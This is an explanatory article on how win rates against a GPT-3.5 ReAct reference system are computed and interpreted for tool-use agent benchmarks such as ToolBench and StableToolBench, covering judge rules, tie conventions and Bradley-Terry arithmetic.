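# Win rates against a GPT-3.5 ReAct baseline: how a fixed reference system shapes the evaluation of tool-use agents

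## What does it mean for a tool-use agent to beat a GPT-3.5 ReAct baseline?

A tool-use agent is a language model together with the program that lets it call outside services, such as a film database or a weather feed, and read the results. Since 2023, many papers on such agents have reported a win rate. To compute it, researchers run the new agent (the candidate) and a fixed older agent (the reference system, or baseline) on the same tasks. Another language model, the judge, compares the two solutions to each task, and the win rate is the share of tasks on which it picks the candidate's. The reference system is usually GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, running under a method called ReAct. This practice took shape for tool use in ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark.

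### One request under ReAct and under DFSDT

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang et al., 2024), the paper that introduced ToolBench, illustrates an agent's work with a user who wants to give a friend a birthday surprise and knows only that the friend's favorite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. A program gives the model this request and documentation for the APIs it may use. An API is an address at which one program can ask another for data or for an action. The model first writes a short thought that it should get some information about Steinfeld. It then names an API for looking her up and supplies her name as the argument. The program makes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows that Steinfeld is 28 and that her recent films include a Spider-Man title. The model can keep writing thoughts and making calls until it calls a special function that ends the run with a final answer.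 In this example, the answer is to buy a Spider-Woman mask, because Steinfeld had voiced that character.

This cycle of thought, call and result is called ReAct. An ordinary agent picks from a set of actions A, each of which does something in the outside world and returns an observation. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) enlarge this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context from which the model picks its next action, so the model can break a goal into parts or note that a plan has failed. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, still describe this loop as the prevailing design, and most deployed frameworks as the loop plus a registry of tools.

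ReAct's weakness is that it follows a single path. Yao and colleagues noticed an error peculiar to ReAct in which the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and cannot get out of the loop. Qin and colleagues found the same problem with APIs, where one mistaken call leads to further mistakes and the model may keep calling an API in the wrong way. Nothing in the loop itself stops this. In a very small pilot by Afoud and Wu, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the two configurations without an outside check answered none of ten questions, and every run continued until it hit a cap on steps or tokens.

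Qin and colleagues proposed a remedy, the depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT). Suppose the model has found the film, searches a shopping API for masks and gets a server error. Under ReAct, it can try something else from that point or call a function named "Finish by Giving Up", which ends the run. Under DFSDT, the same function call closes only the current branch. The program then returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried from there and prompts it to try something different, such as looking for a poster or a gift from another of Steinfeld's films. Qin and colleagues chose to follow one branch to its end before opening the next because a single valid path is enough, and exploring many branches side by side would have required too many model calls.

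Qin and colleagues also left out a step. A classical depth-first search would generate several next moves at each point and rank them, which takes on the order of n log n model calls for n moves if the model compares two at a time. They dropped the ranking because the first move generated usually ranked highest anyway. As a result, DFSDT is identical to ReAct on an easy task, where the model never abandons a branch, and uses the same amount of computation. On a hard task it uses more, so any advantage over ReAct might come entirely from the extra attempts. To check this, they ran a preliminary test with GPT-3.5 in which they restarted ReAct until it had used as much computation as DFSDT. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of tasks that the judge counts as completed, without comparison to an opponent. A single ReAct run reached 35.3%, repeated ReAct 44.5% and DFSDT 63.8%.

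### A model and its scaffold

The instructions that the model receives during this search include the sentence "you cannot return to a previous state". The program around the model does all the backtracking. Researchers call this program the scaffold, or the harness, and it decides what the model sees, how its calls run, when to retry and when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. In that notation the usual reference system is ReAct[GPT-3.5]. Either part can be used without the other. Yao and colleagues ran most of their ReAct experiments on PaLM-540B, a Google model, and GPT-3.5 can also run under DFSDT.

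The scaffold can change an agent's score substantially. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The effect of a scaffold also varies by model. *When Agents Fail* tested four harnesses with each of four models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement, where higher is better, ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, with wide margins of error around both.

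These results come from much stronger models than GPT-3.5, often on longer tasks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ToolBench. But the jump from 35.3% to 63.8% came from changing only the scaffold, so there is little reason to think the effect was smaller in 2023. Showing that an agent is better than GPT-3.5 ReAct is a good deal easier than showing that it is better than GPT-3.5.

### What ToolBench contains

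The tools came from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer APIs. Qin and colleagues gathered 53,190 APIs, removed those that did not work, responded slowly or returned junk such as error pages, and kept 16,464 in 49 categories, from sports to finance.

GPT-3.5 wrote the tasks. For each batch the researchers showed it the documentation of a few APIs and some examples by human experts, and asked for requests that would need those APIs. The tasks come in three types:

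- I1 tasks use the APIs of a single tool (a tool on RapidAPI is a bundle of related APIs).
- I2 tasks combine tools from the same broad category.
- I3 tasks combine tools from the same "collection", a finer grouping of which RapidAPI has more than 500.

For the multi-tool tasks, the researchers drew two to five tools at a time from within parts of the marketplace, because tools picked at random from all of it rarely fit into one sensible request. The requests can still be odd. In the prompt's example, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in downtown Houston for the party.

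Qin and colleagues describe I2 and I3 as harder than I1. In their preliminary test, GPT-3.5 with ReAct had its lowest pass rate on I3 (27.6%), but it passed a slightly larger share of tasks on I2 (40.6%) than on I1 (37.8%). The gain from DFSDT does increase across the three types, from about 20 points on I1 to 30 on I2 and 35 on I3.

Nearly all of the roughly 200,000 requests were used to produce training data. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later overhaul of the benchmark, counts only 1,100 test tasks, divided into five groups of 200 and one group, I3, of 100. Some groups contain new requests for tools in the training data, while others involve tools or whole categories of tools that the training data lacked. In the standard test, the agent does not have to search the 16,464 APIs for the right ones, because the program supplies the APIs used to generate the request.

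### Why a judge, and why one opponent

Qin and colleagues thought it infeasible to write an answer key for ToolBench, as one would for an arithmetic benchmark. The APIs are live services whose responses change over time, and a request such as the birthday surprise has unlimited acceptable solutions. When Guo and colleagues tested the APIs again, only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because access was refused. An answer key from 2023 would therefore have been largely useless within a year. Human graders could compare solutions instead, but they are slow, and Qin and colleagues were surprised to find that even experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better.

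The pass rate needs no opponent, because the judge looks at one solution and decides whether it completes the task. But it counts a bare answer and an excellent one the same. To measure how well an agent had done a task, Qin and colleagues added a comparison modeled on AlpacaEval, an automatic test for chat models. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's response to a prompt with the response of one fixed model, originally OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Its leaderboard page advertises the procedure as "fast, cheap, and reliable". ToolBench kept the procedure but replaced chat responses with whole solution paths, including their calls and results. The fixed opponent was GPT-3.5 with ReAct, and the judge was also GPT-3.5. Qin and colleagues had used the same model family to write the tasks.

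If one of M systems serves as the reference, comparing the others with it takes M − 1 comparisons per task, while comparing every pair takes M(M − 1)/2. For 22 systems, that is 21 comparisons against 231. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used both methods for 22 chat models on 750 prompts. Comparing all pairs took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. The paper counts 16,500 for a single reference, or 22 per prompt, but this includes comparing the reference with itself, and 15,750 would be enough. On ToolBench's 1,100 tasks, the same 22 systems would need 23,100 comparisons with a single reference or 254,100 with all pairs.

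The saving applies only to the judging. Every system still has to attempt every task, and for agents the attempts may well be the larger expense. But researchers can store a fixed opponent's solutions and reuse them. A twenty-third system then adds one comparison per task instead of 22, and its developers only need to run their own agent. With live APIs, all the systems being compared should use the same version of the APIs, as the 2023 preprint of *ToolLLM* already mentions.

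A GPT-3.5 ReAct baseline made sense for the original paper. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prefer to avoid single references, but accept one when there is a natural choice, as when a new method competes with a similar existing one. DFSDT was a replacement for ReAct, and Qin and colleagues trained their own model, ToolLLaMA, on GPT-3.5's solutions. The baseline is less clearly a natural choice for an agent that uses a different model and a different scaffold.

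### Reading 50% and 64%

The reference system has a win rate of 50% by definition. AlpacaEval, for example, lists its reference, text-davinci-003, at exactly 50.0 with a standard error of zero. A candidate at 50% wins as often as it loses against the reference, with each tie counted as half a win. Above 50%, the judge prefers the candidate more often than the reference.

GPT-3.5 with DFSDT scored 64.3% in the main ToolBench test. That means 56.9% wins, 14.7% ties and, by subtraction, 28.4% losses. It does not mean that the agent completed 64.3% of the tasks, although by coincidence its pass rate was almost the same. The two scores need not agree, as the results of Qin and colleagues for GPT-4 with ReAct and for Claude-2 with ReAct show:

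| System | Pass rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct (the reference) | 40.2 | 50 by definition |
| GPT-3.5 with DFSDT | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 with DFSDT | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| Claude-2 with ReAct | 6.8 | 34.4 |

Anthropic's Claude-2 completed only about one task in fifteen but still won a third of its comparisons, because the reference system often failed too. When both agents fail, the judge still looks for the better of the two attempts.

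In the second and third rows, one candidate changed only the reference's scaffold and the other changed only its model, yet their overall win rates were a tenth of a point apart. GPT-4 with ReAct did better on the I3 tasks, by 78.0% to 69.0%, and GPT-3.5 with DFSDT did better on both I2 groups. The single figure of 64% doesn't show these differences. It also depends on an opponent that, by the judge's count, left three tasks in five unfinished. A stronger opponent would presumably have produced a lower figure for both agents. Anyone who relies on such a number has to judge how much of it reflects the candidate and how much reflects GPT-3.5 with ReAct.

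## How is a win over the baseline scored?

A candidate can win a comparison with GPT-3.5 ReAct in two ways. It wins automatically if it completes a task that the reference system fails. If both agents succeed or both fail, it wins when the judge prefers its attempt. The win rate counts both kinds of win, so it combines a difference in pass rates with the judge's assessment of quality. Simple arithmetic can largely separate the two.

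### Pass or fail comes first

In ToolEval, Qin and colleagues' evaluation program, the judge labels each solution Pass, Fail or Unsure before comparing solutions. The label depends partly on whether the task is solvable. A task is solvable if, for example, at least one of the supplied APIs might help with it. It is unsolvable if none of the APIs is relevant, or if the request contains invalid information such as a broken email address.

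On a solvable task, a final answer that completely resolves the request is a Pass. If the APIs returned useful data but the answer leaves part of the request open, it is a Fail. If the text of the answer does not show whether the request was resolved, it is Unsure. An agent that tries all the APIs, gets nothing useful and then gives up or apologizes also receives a Pass, but one that gives up after only a few calls receives a Fail. On an unsolvable task, giving up or refusing is a Pass, and falsely reporting success is a Fail. The judge labels each solution at least four times, and the majority decides.

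These rules suit live APIs, where an agent that reports that a service is down has done about as well as it could. But under these rules, the pass rate is not quite the share of tasks the agent completed.

In practice, ToolEval followed a cruder procedure, according to Guo and colleagues. If the judge labeled a task unsolvable, the solution passed whatever its answer. If the judge labeled a task solvable but rated the answer as unsure, the program picked Pass or Fail at random. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times with ReAct and three times with DFSDT (which they label CoT and DFS) on the same 200 single-tool tasks. The judge rated about as many answers per run as solved with ReAct (16 to 20) as with DFSDT (17 to 22), but the pass rates were 31.5% to 37.5% for ReAct and 46.5% to 55.0% for DFSDT. Most of that gap arose because the judge labeled 54 to 68 tasks unsolvable in the DFSDT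 runs and 23 to 40 in the ReAct runs.

### When the judge compares two solutions

ToolEval then pairs the candidate's solution to each task with the reference system's. If one passed and the other failed, the one that passed wins, and the judge has no further say. Only when both passed or both failed does the judge read the two solutions side by side. Qin and colleagues give it six criteria:

1. Information richness: whether the final answer contains everything the user needs. Two answers that are about equally rich, and rich enough, tie.
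2. Factuality: whether the agent accurately describes what it did and what failed.
3. Reasoning: whether the agent gives a detailed and accurate reason if it could not resolve the request.
4. Milestones: how many intermediate goals the agent reached.
5. Exploration: whether it tried more of the potentially useful APIs.
6. Cost: whether it made fewer redundant calls, if both agents used the same number of APIs.

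The judge again gives at least four verdicts of win, lose or tie, and the majority decides.

The fifth criterion concerns a point on which the human experts disagreed. Some preferred a solution that reached the answer quickly with a few APIs, while others preferred one that tried all the APIs to cross-check the information. ToolEval favors the second kind, since it considers efficiency only when both agents used the same number of APIs. This should help DFSDT, which keeps opening new branches after ReAct has given up. When both agents fail, the criteria mostly favor the one that got further, tried more and explained its failure better.

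Qin and colleagues calculated the published win rate by splitting each tie evenly between the two sides and taking an unweighted average over the six task groups. The I3 group is half the size of the others, so each I3 task counts twice as much as any other task. GPT-4 with ReAct leads GPT-3.5 with DFSDT by a tenth of a point, but it would trail by 63.2% to 63.8% if every task had the same weight.

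### What StableToolBench changed

Guo and colleagues kept this two-stage design for StableToolBench but removed the judgment of solvability from it. Instead, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2) voted in advance on whether each task was solvable, and only the 765 tasks voted solvable were kept. This removed a fifth of the single-tool tasks and about two fifths of the multi-tool ones. Every agent is now tested on the same fixed set, so an agent can no longer gain from the judge's inconsistent rulings on whether a task is solvable.

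The solvable pass rate (SoPR) is the agent's score on this set. A solved task earns one point and an unsure verdict half a point. (The paper lists the values in an order that would give the half point to unsolved tasks, presumably by mistake.) For the solvable win rate (SoWR), a solved task beats an unsolved one, and the judge decides all other pairs. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge because it agreed with human annotators much more often. According to Guo and colleagues' instructions for their code, users have to compute both agents' pass results before the SoWR. The program evaluates each pair three times and keeps the most frequent verdict. The reference system is still GPT-3.5 with ReAct (snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613).

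SoWR scores no longer seem to include ties. Guo and colleagues describe the judge's task as a "win-lose decision", and all 54 group scores in their SoWR table correspond to whole numbers of wins. For example, 75.4% of the 61 I3 tasks is 46 wins. If ties earned half a point, some scores should correspond to half-wins, as many in the original ToolBench table do.

The averages reported with these scores are also worth checking. In September 2024, Guo and colleagues corrected the results for ToolLLaMA after finding problems in the code that ran it. The new table lists an average SoWR of 54.0% for ToolLLaMA with DFSDT, but its six group scores average 46.1%. The listed average therefore places the agent above the reference system, even though the average of its group scores places it below.

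### From pass rates to a win rate

Since a pass always beats a fail, the two pass rates determine much of the win rate. Each task falls into one of four groups, whose shares of the total are b (both agents pass), f (both fail), c (only the candidate passes) and r (only the reference system passes). The candidate's pass rate is p = b + c and the reference system's is q = b + r, so p − q = c − r.

The candidate wins all of c and none of r. Suppose that the remaining pairs, in which both agents have the same status, split evenly between the two. The win rate is then

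W = c + (b + f)/2.

The four shares add up to 1, so b + f = 1 − c − r. Substituting this gives

W = 1/2 + (c − r)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

A candidate needs two extra points of pass rate to gain one point of win rate, no matter how many tasks both agents pass. Say the reference system passes 40 of 100 tasks and the candidate passes 65. If the 65 include all 40, the candidate wins 25 pairs automatically and half of the other 75, for a win rate of 62.5%. If only 26 tasks overlap, it wins 39 pairs automatically, loses 14 automatically, and wins half of the remaining 47, which also gives 62.5%.

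The next table applies the formula to the main results of Qin and colleagues, using the reference system's pass rate of 40.2%. "With retriever" means that ToolLLaMA received APIs picked by a search model instead of the ones used to write the request.

| System | Pass rate (%) | Predicted win rate (%) | Reported win rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with DFSDT | 71.1 | 65.5 | 70.4 | +4.9 |
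| ToolLLaMA with DFSDT and retriever | 67.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | −0.5 |
| ToolLLaMA with DFSDT | 66.7 | 63.3 | 60.0 | −3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with DFSDT | 64.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 57.2 | 58.5 | 64.4 | +5.9 |
| text-davinci-003 with DFSDT | 43.1 | 51.5 | 46.3 | −5.2 |
| ToolLLaMA with ReAct | 29.0 | 44.4 | 47.0 | +2.6 |
| Claude-2 with DFSDT | 22.6 | 41.2 | 43.5 | +2.3 |
| text-davinci-003 with ReAct | 16.5 | 38.2 | 33.2 | −5.0 |
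| Claude-2 with ReAct | 6.8 | 33.3 | 34.4 | +1.1 |

The prediction is off by 3.3 points on average and never by more than 5.9, while the reported win rates span 37 points. So for these ten systems, the pass rates alone predict the win rates fairly well.

The differences in the last column are what the side-by-side comparisons add. If the candidate wins a share s of the same-status pairs (with half credit for ties), the full formula is

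W = 1/2 + (p − q)/2 + (s − 1/2)(b + f).

GPT-4 with ReAct has a pass rate 17 points above the reference system's, so at most 83% of pairs can have the same status. To beat the prediction by 5.9 points, it must have won at least 57% of those same-status pairs. By the same reasoning, ToolLLaMA with DFSDT won at most 46% of its same-status pairs. It passed more tasks than its teacher, GPT-3.5 with DFSDT, but had a lower win rate. With DFSDT, text-davinci-003 passed slightly more tasks than the reference system but lost to it overall, because the judge tended to prefer the reference system's solutions when the two agents had the same status. In these cases the win rate provides information that the pass rate doesn't, as Qin and colleagues intended.

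### Perfect agents and failing agents

An agent that passed every task would automatically win on the 59.8% of tasks that the reference system failed. On the other 40.2%, both agents would pass, and the judge would choose between two successful solutions. If the judge split those choices evenly, the agent's win rate would be 50 + (100 − 40.2)/2 = 79.9%, but it could lie anywhere from 59.8% to 100%. So a win rate of 80% does not mean that an agent fails a fifth of its tasks, and two agents that both pass every task can have very different win rates.

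At the other end of the table, Claude-2 with ReAct passed only 6.8% of tasks. Even if it won every one of those comparisons, they would account for only 6.8 of the 34.4 points in its win rate. Under ToolEval's rules, the other 27.6 points must have come from tasks that both agents failed, so at least four fifths of Claude-2's score comes from failed attempts that were judged better than GPT-3.5's. Tasks that both agents failed made up between 53% and 60% of the total, and Claude-2 won roughly half of those comparisons.

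Comparing two failed attempts still gives some information. An agent that found Hailee Steinfeld's films but no mask to buy got further with the birthday surprise than one that never got past the first call, though neither gave the user a usable answer. Such comparisons affect the win rate most on the I3 tasks, where the reference system passed only 22% and Claude-2 with ReAct passed 14%. Claude-2's win rate there was 47.5%, which could be mistaken for a close match between two good agents if the pass rates were not reported.

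Two rows in the results of Qin and colleagues do not fit the rules. Vicuna and Alpaca, two open chat models, passed no tasks and have a reported win rate of 0.0% under both scaffolds. The reference system also failed about 640 of the 1,100 test tasks. The judge should have compared the failed attempts on those tasks, and an even split would have given each model a win rate of about 30%. The detailed table also lists 0.0% ties for both models, whereas Claude-2 with ReAct, which failed nearly everything, tied in 7.5% of its comparisons. It seems likely that the two models produced nothing the program could compare and that Qin and colleagues entered a zero, although the judge may instead have preferred GPT-3.5 every time. In the first case, a very weak agent can have a win rate of 0% or about 30%, depending on whether its failures are included in the comparison.

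### When the two scores disagree

The formula is much less accurate on StableToolBench, where the reference system's SoPR is 46.6%. The formula predicts a SoWR of about 53% for GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct, which has a SoPR of 53.1%, but Guo and colleagues report 71.3%. For GPT-3.5 with DFSDT (the 0613 snapshot), which has a SoPR of 63.0%, it predicts a SoWR of 58.2%, and the reported figure is 64.7%. GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct ranks first of the ten agents in the table by SoWR but fifth by SoPR, where GPT-3.5 with DFSDT ranks first.

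The half points for unsure answers make the formula only approximate here, but they can hardly explain an 18-point gap. If we ignore them, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct must have won at least about 70% of the pairs that the judge compared directly. GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT also scores 13 points above its predicted win rate, and the older GPT-4 snapshot scores 11 points above with ReAct and 9 with DFSDT. These models may write fuller and more accurate answers than GPT-3.5 even when they solve no more tasks. But the judge was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so better answers may not account for the whole margin.

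This disagreement also affects conclusions about the scaffolds. Guo and colleagues write that DFSDT significantly outperforms ReAct with every model. This is true of SoPR, but when GPT-4 Turbo switches from ReAct to DFSDT, its SoWR falls slightly, from 71.3% to 70.2%, even though its SoPR rises from 53.1% to 60.6%.

More recent data fit the formula better. Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, propose a scaffold named RETO for small models. RETO predicts a rough order for the tools, shows the model only the tools for the current step, and tries to repair calls that fail. The researchers used StableToolBench with GPT-4o as the judge and the same reference system, whose SoPR in their run was 45.4%. They also published the wins, losses and ties behind their scores, so it is possible to check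 the formula:

| System | SoPR (%) | Predicted SoWR (%) | SoWR from the counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with RETO | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| ToolLLaMA with DFSDT | 47.1 | 50.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with RETO | 17.1 | 35.9 | 34.5 |

One prediction is correct to the first decimal place, and another is close. But the top two systems change order again, because Qwen2.5-7B with RETO solves more tasks and ToolLLaMA with DFSDT wins more comparisons. Either system could truthfully be ranked first in a paper proposing it, depending on which column the ranking uses.

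### What to do with ties

A tie can earn the candidate half a win or nothing, or researchers can remove it from the count. Zhe and colleagues give half credit, as Qin and colleagues did. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with RETO on one group of multi-tool tasks (I2 tasks from categories that the training data lacked), they report 32 wins, 62 losses and 30 ties. These 124 comparisons give three different win rates:

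- Counting only wins: 32/124 = 25.8%.
- Dropping the ties: 32/94 = 34.0%.
- Giving half credit: (32 + 15)/124 = 37.9%.

The 12-point spread comes entirely from how ties are counted. Giving ties half credit and dropping them still put the same system ahead, because both methods score the candidate above 50% exactly when it wins more often than it loses. Dropping ties only moves the score further from 50%. In this example, the candidate is 12.1 points below 50% with half credit. Dividing that gap by the share of comparisons with a winner (94/124) gives 16.0 points, the gap when ties are dropped.

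When only wins are counted, a 50% win rate no longer means parity. Two identical agents that always tied would each have a win rate of zero. In the original ToolBench results, ToolLLaMA with ReAct won 45.5% of comparisons on one group of I2 tasks, tied 10.5% and lost 44.0%. It was narrowly ahead of the reference system, but the 45.5% alone would suggest it was behind.

The convention for counting ties can also change the gap between two agents, since some tie far more often than others. Over all 765 tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B with RETO had 84 ties and ToolLLaMA with DFSDT had one. ToolLLaMA leads by 20 points if ties get half credit and by 26 if only wins count. When two scores are close, the convention can even change their order. In the ToolBench averages, GPT-4 with ReAct won 58.3% and tied 12.1%, while GPT-3.5 with DFSDT won 56.9% and tied 14.7%. GPT-4 leads by 1.4 points on wins alone and by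 0.1 points with half credit, but GPT-3.5 leads by 66.7% to 66.3% if ties are dropped.

Papers do not always make clear which convention they use. *ToolGate* (2026), which proposes another tool-use method, defines a win as a better solution than the reference system's and classes an equivalent or worse one as "a tie or loss". That wording fits all three conventions. Separate counts of wins, losses and ties, like those of Zhe and colleagues, would let readers calculate whichever version they need.

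## How much does the score move when the reference system changes?

A stronger reference system lowers every candidate's win rate, and changing the reference also changes the gaps between candidates. An improvement that adds 12 points against a well-matched opponent may add only 4 against one that the candidate nearly always beats. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strengths from paired comparisons, gives a rough idea of the size of these effects.

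### The Bradley-Terry formula

The model assigns each system a single number for its strength. If the candidate has strength s and the reference system has strength r, the candidate wins a comparison with probability

W = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − r))).

The win rate depends only on the difference s − r. Equal strengths give 50%, and each extra unit of strength multiplies the candidate's odds (its wins divided by its losses) by e, or about 2.72. The formula doesn't model ties, so it is only approximate for win rates that count a tie as half a win.

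Suppose candidate B has strength 2 and candidate A, an improved version of B, has strength 2.5. Against a reference system of strength 0, B wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 1/1.135 = 88.1%, and A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.5)) = 1/1.082 = 92.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for two stronger reference systems.

| Strength of the reference | B's win rate (%) | A's win rate (%) | Gap (points) | A's win rate divided by B's | Reduction in losses (%) |
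|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 4.3 | 1.05 | 36 |
| 2.25 | 43.8 | 56.2 | 12.4 | 1.28 | 22 |
| 4.5 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 1.57 | 5 |

A is better than B by the same amount in every row. It would beat B head-to-head 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62.2% of the time, whichever reference system is used. But the gap between their scores is almost three times as large in the middle row as in the other two.

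A small gain in a candidate's strength raises its win rate W by about W(1 − W) times that gain. This factor is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so a candidate that wins 99% of its comparisons gains about a twenty-fifth as many points from the same small improvement as one that wins half.

Researchers normally estimate the strengths from data. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, counts how often each model beats every other model and picks the strengths that make those counts most likely. With only one reference system, this estimation adds nothing, because a candidate's estimated lead over the reference is just the logarithm of its odds. But the odds allow a rough conversion from two win rates to a head-to-head result. In the first row, A's odds are 12.2 and B's are 7.4. The ratio is 1.65, so A's predicted win rate against B is 1.65/2.65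 = 62.2%.

### Claims of "+5 points" or "half the losses"

The same conversion shows how little a gain in points means without the score it started from:

| Old and new win rate (%) | Predicted win rate of the new agent over the old one (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 and 55 | 55.0 |
| 80 and 85 | 58.6 |
| 90 and 95 | 67.9 |
| 94 and 99 | 86.3 |

All four rows are gains of 5 points, but the first implies a slight advantage over the earlier agent and the last a large one. Published gains are often of similar size. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 53 published win-rate comparisons and found a median claimed improvement of about 7 points. That is a modest gain for an agent that goes from 50% to 57%, but an agent that goes from 90% to 97% should beat its predecessor 78% of the time.

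Ratios also depend on the reference system, and a paper that uses a very strong or very weak one can make an improvement sound dramatic by choosing which ratio to report. Suppose a new agent would beat the old one in two of every three comparisons. If the old agent wins 5% of the time against a very strong reference system, the new one should win 9.5%, nearly double the win rate. If the old agent wins 95% against a very weak one, the new agent should win 97.4%, which nearly halves the losses, from 5% to 2.6%. Against a reference system that the old agent beats half the time, the new one would have a third more wins and a third fewer losses.

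### Crowding near 100%

The first version of AlpacaEval used a weak reference system, text-davinci-003, against which it lists win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4, 88.4% for Claude and 86.1% for ChatGPT. The 6.9-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude implies that GPT-4 would win about 73% of direct comparisons, whereas the same gap just above 50% would imply 57%.

GPT-4's score also left only 4.7 points of room for later models. By the formula, a model that beat GPT-4 in two of every three comparisons would score 97.6%, and one that beat it in four of every five would score 98.8%. Near 100%, the gaps between systems shrink faster than the sampling error, so good systems become harder to tell apart. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a stronger reference system, GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against itself and so leaves room for better models.

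A very strong reference system causes the same crowding near zero. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the strongest of their 22 chat models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If o3 is the reference and the judge records only wins and losses, every other model loses on those prompts, so they don't help distinguish between the models.

The judges used five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, so a narrow loss could score higher than a heavy one. Even so, with o3 as the reference system and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, only 45.5% of comparisons were informative, meaning that two candidates received different verdicts on the same prompt. The figure was 50.9% when the reference was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, and 61.1% when it was o3 Mini, a mid-ranked model.

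### How well the formula holds

The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that one number per system is enough to predict every pairing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chat models. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, the study compared the direct results with those implied by the shared opponents. For unrelated models the two agreed almost perfectly, with each unit of implied log-odds corresponding to 0.99 units in the direct votes.

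For related models, the direct results were more lopsided than the formula predicts. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that closely related models share most of their quirks, so people compare them on the few details that differ.

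This could matter for tool-use agents, since a candidate often uses the same model as the reference system. GPT-3.5 with DFSDT scored 64.3% against GPT-3.5 with ReAct. If the factor of 1.37 applied here too, the same agent would win only about 61% against an equally strong but unrelated system. That is a guess, because the factor comes from the votes of people comparing chat answers, and nobody has measured it for two scaffolds around one model. But it suggests that comparing related systems may make an improvement look larger than it would against other opponents.

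### One agent against seven references

Most papers on ToolBench compare an agent only with GPT-3.5 using ReAct. *SwissNYF* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compares its scaffold, TOPGUN, with seven reference systems. In TOPGUN, the model writes a Python program for the whole task instead of calling one API at a time, then tests and repairs the program with dummy versions of the APIs. For the ToolBench test, the researchers used GPT-4 as the model, ran the resulting plan with the real APIs and evaluated the solutions with ToolEval. They averaged seven runs for each comparison.

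Two of the averages Kumar and colleagues published do not match their scores for the six task groups. They report 80.3% against GPT-4 with ReAct and 78.6% against GPT-4 with DFSDT, but the group scores average 81.1% and 75.2%. The other five averages match. The table below uses the recalculated figures and adds Qin and colleagues' results for each reference system.

| Reference system | Its win rate over GPT-3.5 with ReAct (%) | Its pass rate (%) | TOPGUN's win rate over it (%) | Bradley-Terry prediction (%) |
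|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA with ReAct | 47.0 | 29.0 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct | 50 by definition | 40.2 | 86.5 | used for the predictions |
| ToolLLaMA with DFSDT | 60.0 | 66.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| ToolLLaMA with DFSDT and retriever | 63.1 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with DFSDT | 64.3 | 64.8 | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 64.4 | 57.2 | 81.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4 with DFSDT | 70.4 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 73.0 |

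TOPGUN's score varies by 11 points depending on the reference system. I predicted its win rate against each reference system by dividing TOPGUN's odds of beating GPT-3.5 with ReAct, based on its 86.5% win rate, by the reference system's odds of beating the same baseline. The predictions are off by 2 points on average and by 3.3 at most. That is a good fit, considering that the reference systems' own win rates come from an earlier evaluation with live APIs.

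The table also shows the compression of gaps. GPT-4 with DFSDT beat GPT-3.5 with ReAct in 70.4% of their comparisons, and TOPGUN beat GPT-4 with DFSDT in 75.2% of theirs, so the second step was, if anything, larger. It looks smaller when both systems are scored against GPT-3.5 with ReAct, because GPT-4 with DFSDT is 20.4 points above an even score and TOPGUN is only another 16.1 points higher.

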